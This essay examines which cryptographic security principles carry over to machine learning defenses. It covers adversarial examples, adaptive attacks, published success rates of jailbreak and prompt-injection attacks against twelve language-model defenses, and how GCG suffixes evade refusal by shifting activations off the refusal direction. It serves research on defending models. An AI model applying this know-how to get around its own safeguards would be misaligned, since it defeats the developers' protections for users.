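# Which cryptographic security principles carry over to machine learning defenses

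## The cryptographic principles and what a machine learning defense is

Cryptography is the study of how to keep information secret or unaltered when others try to read or change it. Its established design principles include assuming that the enemy knows the method and hiding only a key, adding a random salt to each stored password, and proving that any successful attack would also solve a problem believed to be hard. Machine learning produces programs whose behavior comes from data instead of hand-written rules. These programs have security problems of their own, and people who design defenses for them often borrow from cryptography. A principle carries over if it still gives security when applied to a model, which depends on what the principle assumes.

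### Kerckhoffs's principle and keys

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La Cryptographie Militaire*, a survey of military ciphers that set out six requirements for any system an army might use over the telegraph. Some are now dated, but the second has become a central rule of cryptography. In modern terms, a system's security must depend only on its keys, and the designer should assume that everything else, including the algorithm, is public (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*). The mathematician Claude Shannon expressed the same idea as "the enemy knows the system".

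A key is an easily replaced secret value, and the designer intends the system's security to depend on it alone. Suppose two offices exchange messages with a published cipher and a key of 128 random bits, and a thief steals one of the cipher machines. If the clerk has cleared the key from it, the thief learns only the published method. If the key is still in the machine, the offices pick another 128 bits and carry on. Had the security depended on keeping the machine's wiring secret, they would have had to design a new machine and ship it to everyone. Kerckhoffs's third requirement was that keys be easy to change. Petitcolas reads it together with the second as a general rule that each secret is a place where the system can break, so a designer should keep few secrets and make them easy to replace.

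The principle does not require anyone to publish a design. Kerckhoffs asked only that a system stay secure even if the enemy has a copy, as the security researcher Steve Bellovin notes in a quotation in an online encyclopedia article also titled *Kerckhoffs' Principle*. Keeping the design secret can still slow an attacker down. The British, for example, were slowed by not knowing how the keyboard of the German Enigma machine connected to its rotors. But publishing a design lets experts look for flaws in it. Robert Morris and Ken Thompson, who built the password system of the Unix operating system at Bell Laboratories, advertised their algorithm and invited attacks on it. They judged in *Password Security* (1979) that this had saved them trouble.

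Cryptographers measure security in bits. A system has k bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^k steps. For a good cipher with a 128-bit key, the best known attack is little better than trying every key, and a machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need around ten billion billion years. The length of a secret sets only an upper limit on the security it provides. Morris and Thompson describe an installation that assigned its users random passwords of eight characters, drawn from lower-case letters and digits. There are about 2^41 such strings, and a PDP-11/70, a minicomputer of the time, would have needed 112 years to try them all. But the program that generated the passwords had only 2^15 possible starting values, so it could produce only 32,768 different passwords, which gave 15 bits of security instead of 41. A friendly user tried them all and had every password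 on the system in about a minute.

### Hash functions and salts

If a system stores its users' passwords as plain text, anyone who copies the file gets all of them. To prevent this, systems usually store only a hash of each password. A hash function quickly turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, and no one can feasibly work back from the output to the input. Cryptographers usually also require collision resistance, which means that no one can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. When a user logs in, the system hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash.

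An attacker with the file can still guess passwords, because people choose weak ones. Of 3,289 passwords that Morris and Thompson collected, 86 percent were either very short or in an available dictionary or list of names. A five-minute dictionary search found about a third of the collection. The attacker can also reuse the same work across accounts. A table of a billion likely passwords and their hashes, computed once, works against 1,000 stolen accounts as well as against one, and the attacker can prepare it months before stealing anything.

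A salt prevents an attacker from reusing the same hashes against every account. It is a random value, different for each target and not necessarily secret, that the system combines with the password before hashing. Two users with the same password then have different hashes, so the attacker has to hash the billion guesses separately for each account, which takes a trillion hashes for the thousand accounts. Morris and Thompson used 12-bit salts, which gave each password 4,096 possible hashes and multiplied the work of testing a guess against a large collection of passwords by the same factor. They noted that a salt adds no work for an attacker who starts from scratch and wants one particular password. Protecting a single account requires a better password or a slower hash, and Morris and Thompson slowed theirs by running the encryption step 25 times.

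Current practice is to store salts and keys separately. In its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires a salt of at least 32 bits, which allows about four billion possible values. It has the system store the salt with the hash, so a thief will find both. NIST also recommends a further step with a secret key, which must be stored elsewhere, preferably in protected hardware. The design does not rely on hiding the salts, but a thief who obtains the key removes the protection that the further step adds.

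### Provable security

For a long time, people trusted a cipher because clever people had failed to break it. Provable security adds a mathematical argument, which starts by defining what "break" means. Cryptographers do this with a security game between an attacker and a referee. In the usual game for encryption, the attacker submits two messages of equal length. The referee picks one at random, encrypts it under a secret key and returns the result, and the attacker has to say which message it was. Random guessing wins half the time. *CIPHR* (2026), a paper on protecting chip designs from copying, gives the standard security condition for such games, which is that the attacker wins with probability at most 1/2 + ξ(λ). Here λ is the security parameter (such as the key length) and ξ is a negligible function, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial as λ grows.

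Nobody can check every possible attacker, so the proof is a reduction, which shows that anyone who could break the system could also solve a problem believed to be hard. For example, a simple cipher stretches a short key into a long string of random-looking bits, called the pad, and adds the pad to a single message bit by bit. The hardness assumption is that no efficient program can tell such a pad from truly random bits.

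Suppose someone has an attacker that wins the game 60 percent of the time. That person can use it to test whether strings of bits are truly random or came from the cipher. For each string, they play the referee, encrypt one of the attacker's two messages with the string as the pad, and check whether the attacker guesses right. If the string is truly random, the encrypted message contains no information about the original, so the attacker is right exactly half the time. If the string came from the cipher, the attacker is right 60 percent of the time. With enough strings from the same source, the person can tell which source it is, which the assumption rules out. So either no such attacker exists or the assumption is false.

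The proof therefore moves the doubt from a particular cipher to a problem that many researchers have tried to solve, but the doubt remains. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a much faster attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, which researchers at the AI company found in July 2026 while working with one of its models. Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, explains that the attack roughly halves HAWK's bits of security. Halving a scheme's security from 128 bits to 64 reduces the work of breaking it from 2^128 steps to 2^64, which is far less than half. The attack does not work against Falcon, a related scheme that rests on a different hard problem.

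Widely used systems face the same risk. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company's researchers had discovered flaws in some cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods, though neither company sees an immediate threat to the public. A proof also doesn't cover the code that implements a scheme. Anthropic had earlier found flaws caused by programmers' mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries.

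Asymptotic guarantees also differ from concrete ones. An asymptotic guarantee describes security as the security parameter λ grows without limit, while a concrete guarantee, stated in bits, describes the security of the key in use today. A scheme whose best attack takes 2^(λ/10) steps satisfies the asymptotic definition because that number grows exponentially, but with a 128-bit key the attack takes only about 7,000 steps.

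The gap can also run the other way, when an attack that scales well is still impractical at the sizes in use. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST's new standards against future quantum computers rest on lattices. For a fixed number of components in the lattice, the algorithm's running time grows roughly like n to the power log n, where n is the size of each component, which is far slower than cryptographers had expected of any attack. Yet the standards use small fixed sizes, 256, 512 or 1024, and Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, concludes that the result leaves deployed keys as strong as they were. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers called the Cryptography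 Incident Review Group (CIRG), estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest standard keys, and that older attacks need far fewer than the new one. CIRG nevertheless expects improvements, and recommends systems whose parts engineers can replace quickly.

### What a defended model is

A machine learning model is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. An image classifier, for example, takes the brightness of every pixel and returns a score for each possible label. A training program adjusts the weights using many labeled pictures until the scores are mostly right, so the developers don't have to write down what makes a picture a cat. A defended model also includes measures to keep it working when someone tries to make it fail, such as a different kind of training, a filter on the inputs, some randomness, or a secret.

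The best-studied attack is the adversarial example, an input altered, usually slightly, so that the model gives a wrong output. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition. Given a natural input x, a distance measure D and a small number ε, x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′. For images, D is often the largest change to any single pixel, so ε limits how much each pixel can change. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. For example, someone hiding a malicious program from a detector needs it to be labeled "harmless" and gains nothing if a harmless program is flagged as malicious.

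Language models made a new attack possible, the jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The limit on distance mostly doesn't apply to jailbreaks, because the attacker can write any prompt. Other attacks use repeated queries, either to change an input a little at a time and observe the answers, or to collect enough answers to train a working copy of the model.

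Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, while a black-box attacker sees only its answers to queries. Black-box attackers can often build an attack against a model of their own and rely on transfer, the tendency of an attack built against one model to work on another. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle directly. They argue that a designer should assume the attacker knows how the defense works, even if the weights stay hidden, because it is not reasonable to expect the algorithm to remain secret. They add that a defense that holds against white-box attackers also holds against black-box ones, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

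Security researchers call these assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities a threat model. Like the security game in cryptography, it defines what counts as a break. If a designer promises robustness only to changes below a certain size, an attack that makes larger changes does not break that promise, though it may show that the defense is of little use.

Most machine learning defenses have no counterpart to the cryptographic reduction, since nobody can show that fooling the model would also solve a well-known hard problem. Designers instead run known attacks and report how often the model still answers correctly. Carlini and colleagues explain that this is weak evidence because robustness is a negative goal, a claim that no attack works. Random trials can easily miss rare failures, and an attacker does not search at random. If a system fails on one input in a billion,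 a million random tests have just under a 0.1 percent chance of finding the failure.

Testing against known attacks also misleads, because their inventors tuned them to earlier defenses. A defense needs to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defense. Many attacks on classifiers follow the gradient, which measures how the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Some defenses scramble the gradient, which makes the standard attacks fail but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. An attacker who knows about the scrambling can still find them by estimating the same information from queries or by optimizing a different mathematical objective. Most proposed defenses have fallen soon after publication, often to attacks of this kind.

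The gradient helps an attacker because a model, unlike a cipher, reveals partial success. When a password guess is wrong by one letter, the hash gives no sign that it was close, so the attacker must try the possibilities one at a time, and counting them gives a meaningful measure of security in bits. If a small change to an image lowers a model's score for "cat" from 0.91 to 0.88, the attacker knows which way to go, and the enormous number of possible images offers little protection.

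### When a secret can protect a model

Some designers answer that a model should have a key, like any other system. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defense may keep a small amount of information secret, on two conditions. The secret must be easily replaceable, with an efficient way to generate a new one if it leaks. It must also be non-extractable, meaning that an attacker who queries the system should learn nothing about it.

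The first condition, that the secret be easy to replace, is Kerckhoffs's third requirement. The second, that using the system not reveal the secret, is what a cipher's security proof provides. The weights of a large model meet neither condition well, because replacing them usually means expensive retraining and every answer the model gives carries some information about them.

Carlini and colleagues illustrate the conditions with two uses of randomness. In the first, the defense draws new random values each time it processes an input. The attacker may know the distribution but not the values, and learning one draw would not help with the next. This satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle. In the second, the designer picks one random vector, keeps it secret and adds it to every output of the network. Suppose the undefended classifier gives a photograph scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the defended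 one returns 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4. An attacker who can work out the first set of scores can subtract it from the second to get the secret vector, (0.2, −0.1, 0.3). The designer can quickly replace the secret with a new random vector, but the attacker can recover that one in the same way with a single query.

Meeting both conditions shows that the secret is sound, but not that hiding it stops the attack. In a good cipher, the wrong key is useless, and nothing an attacker can prepare will work for most keys at once. Randomness in a model may not provide this protection. An attacker who knows the distribution, but not which draw the defense will make, can draw many samples, test an altered image against all of them on a copy of the model, and keep adjusting the image until it fools the model on most draws.

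For any principle taken from cryptography, a designer has to ask what it assumes, whether the model satisfies that assumption, and what the evidence shows. A salt, for example, assumes an attacker who saves effort by reusing work across targets. For many defenses, the evidence is a set of measured attack success rates, and how informative they are depends largely on how well the attacks were adapted to the defense. Other defenses come with a theorem. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one person's data can change an algorithm's output, and a zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything more. For these defenses, the designer has to find out exactly which statement the theorem covers and whether it is the one users care about.

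## Publishing how a defense works

Kerckhoffs's principle applies to both designing and testing systems. Designers who follow it build a system to stay secure even if the attacker knows everything except the key, and testers assume the attacker has that knowledge. Machine learning researchers adopted the testing rule over several years, and most of the defenses they tested this way failed. Few of those defenses follow the design rule, because they have no key, so publishing them has different consequences from publishing a system that has one.

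### How tests by informed attackers became standard

In 2018 the machine learning conference ICLR accepted nine papers whose authors argued, without a proof, that their defenses worked against white-box attackers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested all nine in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and found that seven relied on scrambled, or "obfuscated", gradients. They adapted attacks to each of the seven and broke six completely and one partly, while staying within the limits on image changes that the defense's designers had set.

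One of the broken defenses resized each image by a random amount and added a random border before classifying it. Its designers tested it against attacks that assumed a few fixed resizing patterns, and the classifier still got 32.8 percent of the images right. They dismissed an attack covering many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, and accuracy fell to zero.

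The two defenses that held up were forms of adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples and train the model to classify them correctly. The better one kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, when the attacker could change each pixel by about 3 percent of its range. Another team had combined adversarial training with a new way of encoding pixels and reported 80 percent accuracy under the same limit. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30 percent. The combined defense did worse than adversarial training alone because its developers had trained the model against a weak attack.

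Athalye and colleagues also say that a tester should assume the attacker knows at least the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. The attack should come after the designers have fully specified the defense. If the designers then change it, the attacker can attack again.

Designers took this advice. The share of defense papers that included an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They picked 13 recent defenses from leading conferences, almost all of which had been tested with an adaptive attack, and circumvented every one. Many designers had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defense without changing it to suit their own. The attacks that succeeded were simpler than those in the original papers and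 used only known tools. The code for all 13 defenses was public or available on request. A good test therefore requires working hard to break the defense as well as knowing how it works.

Researchers have tried to make this work easier. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that partly automates adaptive attacks by recombining pieces of existing ones, which Tramèr and colleagues had thought could not be done. On 10 of 24 defended models, the tool found between 3.0 and 50.8 percent more adversarial examples than the best standard test, and it did about as well or better on the rest. Another shortcut was less successful. Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as a black-box attack that works better than a white-box one, and researchers began to treat a defense without these signs as sound. *Gradient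 Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out that the list does not cover every case.

Adversarial training still remains effective against adaptive attacks, but it reduces accuracy on ordinary images and protects only against the kinds of change the developers trained for. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no defense yet combines practical robustness with provable guarantees at the scale of current systems.

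### Twelve defenses for language models

When attention moved to language models, many designers went back to testing defenses against fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 published defenses. Some of the defenses were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model will read, such as an email, to turn the model against its user. The researchers used automated searches and ran a public competition with more than 500 participants.

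| Defense | How it is meant to work | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt, tuned against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known attacks | Every case tested |
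| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a hidden string | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a hidden request and compares its actions | 95% |

The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defenses. Fixed attacks worked as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 percent against MetaSecAlign. The rates are not comparable across defenses because Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each paper's own test procedure.

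The MELON result gives a rough measure of how much secrecy protects a defense. The automated search succeeded 76 percent of the time without any knowledge of the defense, and 95 percent of the time when the attacker knew the paper and the implementation. For this one defense on one model, secrecy stopped about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The competition's human participants had only limited information about the systems, yet on a selected set of cases they collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69 percent for the automated search.

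Nasr and colleagues did not try to measure how much effort it takes to break each defense. Their results show that a determined attacker can get past the defenses, but a defense that fails this test may still stop casual attackers. They make this point about detectors, which they consider useful as one part of a larger system.

### Why disclosure costs a model more than a cipher

An attacker who steals a detector for harmful prompts can test prompts on it privately and send only those that pass, whereas a cipher machine stolen without its key is not useful to the thief. The detector has no key to replace, so its owner has to retrain or redesign it, and the attacker can then start again on the new version.

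If a defense works only because attackers have not studied it, publishing it removes all its protection. Adversarial training loses nothing by being public, because its designers published it from the start and its 47 percent accuracy is against an attacker who knows everything about it. Designers can find out which kind of defense they have by testing it against an informed attacker.

A defense can fail even when attackers never learn its secret. Data Sentinel relies on a hidden string that a designer could easily replace. Attackers found text that changed the model's task without triggering the defense's check, so they did not need to learn the string, and replacing it would not have stopped them. Image classifiers with a secret key raise the same question of whether an attacker can ignore the key.

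Attacking a language model also takes far less work than breaking a good cipher. Nasr and colleagues describe existing automated attacks on language models as slow and expensive, but one of the best known makes 512 queries in each of 500 rounds. That is 256,000 queries, or about 2^18, compared with 2^128 steps for a good 128-bit cipher. They argue that a defense is not hard to break in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of ordinary processors can defeat it in a day.

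Papernot (2018) reached a similar view in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* by going through ten principles for secure computer systems that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in the 1970s. One of them, open design, is close to Kerckhoffs's principle and holds that the design of a security mechanism should not be secret. Papernot argues that secrecy does little for a model's owner, because an insider may leak the model or someone may recover it from a device that runs it. Even an attacker who can only send queries can train a copy on the model's answers and rely on attacks against the copy also working against the original. Papernot contrasts secrecy with differential privacy, whose guarantee holds no matter what the attacker knows.

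Another of the ten principles, economy of mechanism, is to keep security mechanisms small and simple. Papernot notes that carefully implemented adversarial training can outperform many elaborate schemes, which fits what happened to the pixel encoding. Papernot also observes that cryptography advanced quickly once researchers had formally defined the security game. Much of machine learning is also mathematical, so a similar framework might be possible, but nobody has precise bounds on how a model's training performance carries over to new inputs.

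### What an attacker gains from knowing that a defense exists

A company can disclose that its model has a defense without disclosing how the defense works. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, asked whether even this helps an attacker. Their attacker cannot see the target model's weights or query it in advance, so the attacker develops attacks on their own model, called a surrogate, and relies on those attacks also working on the target. The surrogate can be an ordinary model or one with a defense.

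Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks using 181 models trained on CIFAR-10 or on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attacks worked best when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended, but the two did not need the same defense. On CIFAR-10, undefended targets misclassified 77.4 percent of the altered images when the surrogate was also undefended, and 25.3 percent when it was defended. Defended targets misclassified 14.8 percent with an undefended surrogate and 20.4 percent with a defended one. Their error rate without any attack was about 12.3 percent, so the attacks added about 2.5 percentage points with an undefended surrogate and 8.1 with a defended one. Earlier benchmarks had used only undefended surrogates, and so had underestimated these attacks.

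The researchers then modeled the choice as a game. The attacker wants the error rate to be high and the defender wants it to be low. If the defender keeps the choice secret, both sides choose at once, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. If the defender is transparent, the defender chooses first and the attacker responds, which is called a Stackelberg game. For one of the stronger attacks, VNI-FGSM, the error rates on ImageNet in percent were:

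| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

A transparent defender should use the defended model. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate and gets an error rate of 36.41 percent, compared with 58.16 percent if the defender had announced an undefended model. A secretive defender can do slightly better by choosing at random. Let q be the probability of using the undefended model. The attacker's two options are equally good when

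58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q),

which gives q ≈ 0.215. The error rate is then 36.07 percent whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so transparency costs the defender 0.34 percentage points.

Transparency hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, transparency made no difference on CIFAR-10 and hurt the defender by 0.18 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that concealing whether a model is defended can help the defender. The benefit is small because a sensible attacker will guess that a valuable model probably has a defense. In the example above, the attacker's best strategy even under secrecy is to use a defended surrogate about 95 percent of the time.

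The game also supports secrecy less than it seems to, because the defender only needs to hide the result of a random draw. If the defender announces that it will pick the undefended model with probability 0.215 but hides which model was drawn, the attacker still gets 36.07 percent, the same as under full secrecy. The transparent version of the game leaves out this option because it makes the defender commit to a single model. The draw works like a key, and the method of choosing can be public, as Kerckhoffs's principle recommends.

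### Secrecy as a cost to attackers

Hiding a design can slow an attacker down, as it did with Enigma. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) accept this in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, but argue that relying on secrecy as the main protection is risky and can make the owner overconfident.

Several of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles fit this more modest use. Work factor means comparing the effort needed to get past a mechanism with the attacker's resources. Papernot gives the example of puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. Making the puzzles too hard for a model achieves little if people will solve them in bulk for low pay. Under fail-safe defaults, a service would withhold its answer when the model's confidence is low. An attacker can adapt to the confidence threshold, but only with extra effort. Compromise recording means keeping reliable logs so that the owner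 can detect an attack even if they failed to prevent it.

Limits on queries make attacks harder still. Fenaux and colleagues argue that a company can prevent white-box attacks by keeping its weights secret and can mostly counter black-box attacks by limiting queries. At 1,000 queries a day, the attack that needs 256,000 queries would take one account more than eight months. But an attacker with 256 accounts could finish in a day, and an attack that relies on transfer may need only one query to the target. Logs are also hard to interpret. Papernot wrote in 2018 that it was unclear how to tell the queries of someone copying a model from those of an ordinary user.

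### Secrecy as a barrier to testers

Secrecy also makes systems harder to study for people who would report a flaw instead of exploiting it. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models this as a game in which hackers with good or bad intentions decide which systems to examine. Suppose a flaw is worth $10,000 to someone who reports it and $100,000 to someone who sells it to criminals, and each has a one in ten chance of finding it first. Their expected gains are then $1,000 and $10,000. If studying a closed system takes $5,000 worth of effort, only the seller will do it, but both will examine an open system if doing so costs nothing.

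Park and Park prove that, when there are enough hackers, malicious hackers are more likely to be the first to find the flaws in a closed system than in an open one. The proof assumes that malicious hackers tend to gain more from a flaw and that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems for free. This result does not contradict the one on surrogate models, because Park and Park study who finds a flaw first, while Fenaux and colleagues study how well an attack works against fixed defenses.

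The argument for openness depends on whether the owner can fix a flaw once someone finds it. Park and Park treat a well-meaning person's discovery of a flaw as the better outcome because the owner can then fix it, but they do not model the repair. A software company can often release a patch, but the owner of an image classifier has no comparable remedy for a new adversarial example, since adversarial training leaves many others. Hall and colleagues mention that some people think biosecurity is a better comparison than computer security because flaws in AI systems are hard to fix. They also note that if a developer publishes the exact measure a system optimizes, people may learn to game it, which makes the system less useful. They know of no good parallel in security research. But a description without the measure gives outsiders a very incomplete picture of the system.

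Hall and colleagues therefore favor disclosure in stages, which has become common in computer security. A researcher tells the developer about a flaw privately and publishes it after the developer has had time to respond. Many AI companies make the first step difficult because their terms of service forbid or discourage the testing needed to find flaws.

### What Anthropic withholds about its safeguards

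In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. They include measures against universal jailbreaks and against theft of the model's weights by outsiders. Anthropic described the components publicly and said that the first version would almost certainly be imperfect. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of an internal document. It gives three examples of what the company left out: proprietary information, information that could help threat actors, and preliminary analyses that were still changing. Only the second was left out for security reasons, on the assumption that secrecy makes attacks harder. Withholding proprietary information protects the company's business, and would do so even if disclosure had no effect on security.

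Anthropic (2026) revised its policy on risk reports on 8 July 2026. Public versions must now show where the company has removed material, so readers can at least see where an argument has gaps. Several outside reviewers may now each read different unredacted sections, which lets them check some of what the public cannot see.

Confidential access can satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle as a rule for testing, because only the testers need to know how the defense works. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers the details of every defense in a system. Reviewing a report is a weaker check, because the reviewers read about the safeguards but may not attack them. Dividing the report among reviewers weakens the check further if no single outsider can see how the safeguards work together. An attacker with a stolen copy of the system could see this.

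## Salting a language model against reused attacks

A salt's only purpose is to stop an attacker from reusing the same work against many targets, so publishing a defense that relies only on a salt should not weaken it. Language models are open to this kind of reuse because many companies run the same few models with little customization, and an attacker who builds a jailbreak on one copy can try it on all the others. *Locking it down* (2025), by Tamás Vörös of the security company Sophos, compares such jailbreaks to rainbow tables, precomputed tables for turning stolen password hashes back into passwords.

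Companies often fine-tune a model before using it, training it further on examples of their own task. This gives limited protection against jailbreaks developed on the original model. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) took jailbreaks built on publicly released models and tested them on fine-tuned versions that the attacker could neither inspect nor query. The jailbreaks worked best on versions fine-tuned from the same model used to build them.

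Sophos's defense against reused attacks on large language models (LLMs) is "LLM salting", which Vörös presented at a conference in October 2025. It fine-tunes a model to change how the model represents refusal internally.

### The refusal direction

When a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations, which researchers treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. To find the refusal direction r, they average the activations over a set of harmful prompts and over a set of harmless ones, and subtract:

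r = (average for harmful prompts) − (average for harmless prompts).

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then r would be (4, 0), because the two kinds of prompt differ on average only in the first number. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) introduced this method for studying refusals. Subtracting the direction from a model's activations makes the model refuse fewer harmful prompts, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

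Sophos tested its defense against Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that adds a short, meaningless-looking suffix to a harmful request. The attacker uses the model's gradient to choose a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its answer with something like "Sure, here is". In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 such suffixes for each of four models. The suffixes that also worked on other requests or other models were mainly those that pushed the activations most strongly away from the refusal direction. In the two-number example, a good suffix might move a harmful request from (5, 2) to (1, 2), where the rest of the model processes it as harmless. The same suffix should then work on any copy with the same refusal direction, and Vörös found that ordinary fine-tuning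 leaves that direction almost unchanged.

### How salting works and how Sophos tested it

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which in LLM salting has two terms. The first is the standard cross-entropy term, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the responses in the training examples. Some of those responses are refusals, so this term trains the model to keep refusing. The second term penalizes the model when its activations on harmful prompts align with r, the direction Vörös measured on the original model. Cosine similarity is the usual measure of alignment. It is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Together, the two terms train the model to refuse with a different pattern of activations.

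Vörös applied the penalty only in layers 16 to 20, where the activations during refusals aligned best with r. Ordinary instructions made up 90 percent of the training examples, and the other 10 percent came from AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests.

Vörös tested salting on two openly available chat models, LLaMA-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, using 300 GCG jailbreaks for each that always worked on the original model. After salting, 2.75 percent of them still worked on LLaMA-2-7B and 1.35 percent on Vicuna-7B. On LLaMA-2-7B, about 40 to 60 percent still worked after ordinary fine-tuning or a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model. The ordinary fine-tuning used the same examples without the second term, so the second term must account for the further drop.

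Salting did not measurably change either model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where the original models scored 46.8 and 49.2 percent. But MMLU does not measure whether a model refuses too many reasonable requests.

### Whether two salted models differ from each other

Unlike a salted password hash, the loss Vörös describes includes no random value for each copy. Every copy of LLaMA-2-7B starts with the same r, and the second term pushes them all away from it. Vörös suggests that salting in effect reverses the refusal direction, so the old suffixes push the model toward refusing. If so, because a direction has only one opposite, the salted copies may closely resemble one another.

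Copies could still differ by accident, for example because the training program took the examples in a different order. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They gave each of 75 pretrained models with a billion weights the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, and then tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on all 150 resulting models. Success rates on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.984 between two models with the same pretraining. None of these models had a salting term, but the result suggests that repeating the same fine-tuning does not produce a model with different weaknesses.

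Pretraining a model again from scratch lowered the correlation further, to 0.811. But the prompts that worked best on one model still worked about 93 percent as often on another pretrained separately on the same data, whereas a new password salt would have made all the earlier work useless. Pretraining also takes a lot of computing to produce a random value. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each pretraining run for a model the size of LLaMA-2-7B took about 15,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor (GPU).

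Drawing a random direction for each copy of the model and training that copy to refuse along it would be closer to salting. This may be possible, since *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports several independent refusal directions. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026) does use random values, but to defend against a different attack, in which someone who has the weights finds the refusal direction and removes it. The defense edits the model's weights so that random "aliases" replace the activations that cause refusals, while later parts of the model still recognize the aliases.

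In *Getting salty with LLMs*, a preview of the talk, Sophos said that salting forces attackers to recompute their attacks for each salted copy. The published test does not establish this, because all 300 jailbreaks came from unsalted models. Testing the claim would require salting two copies separately, building jailbreaks on the first and trying them on the second. Vörös reports neither such a test nor any attack built directly against a salted model.

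The weights of LLaMA-2-7B and both sets of training examples are public, so an attacker who has read about the method can salt a copy, measure its new refusal direction with the same subtraction, and run GCG on it. If salted copies resemble one another, the resulting suffixes will work on the copies that companies run. Similarly, Fenaux and colleagues found that attacks on defended image classifiers worked better when the attacker had practiced on a defended model.

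### A different key in each image classifier

In *Sitatapatra*, Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019) had already tried giving each network its own random value. They considered a company that sells cameras with the same image classifier to banks and households. An attacker who cannot experiment on the camera in a bank vault can buy the cheap household camera, build adversarial examples on it and use them at the bank. The researchers call the random value a key, but it works much like a salt, because its main purpose is to stop an attack on one network from working on another.

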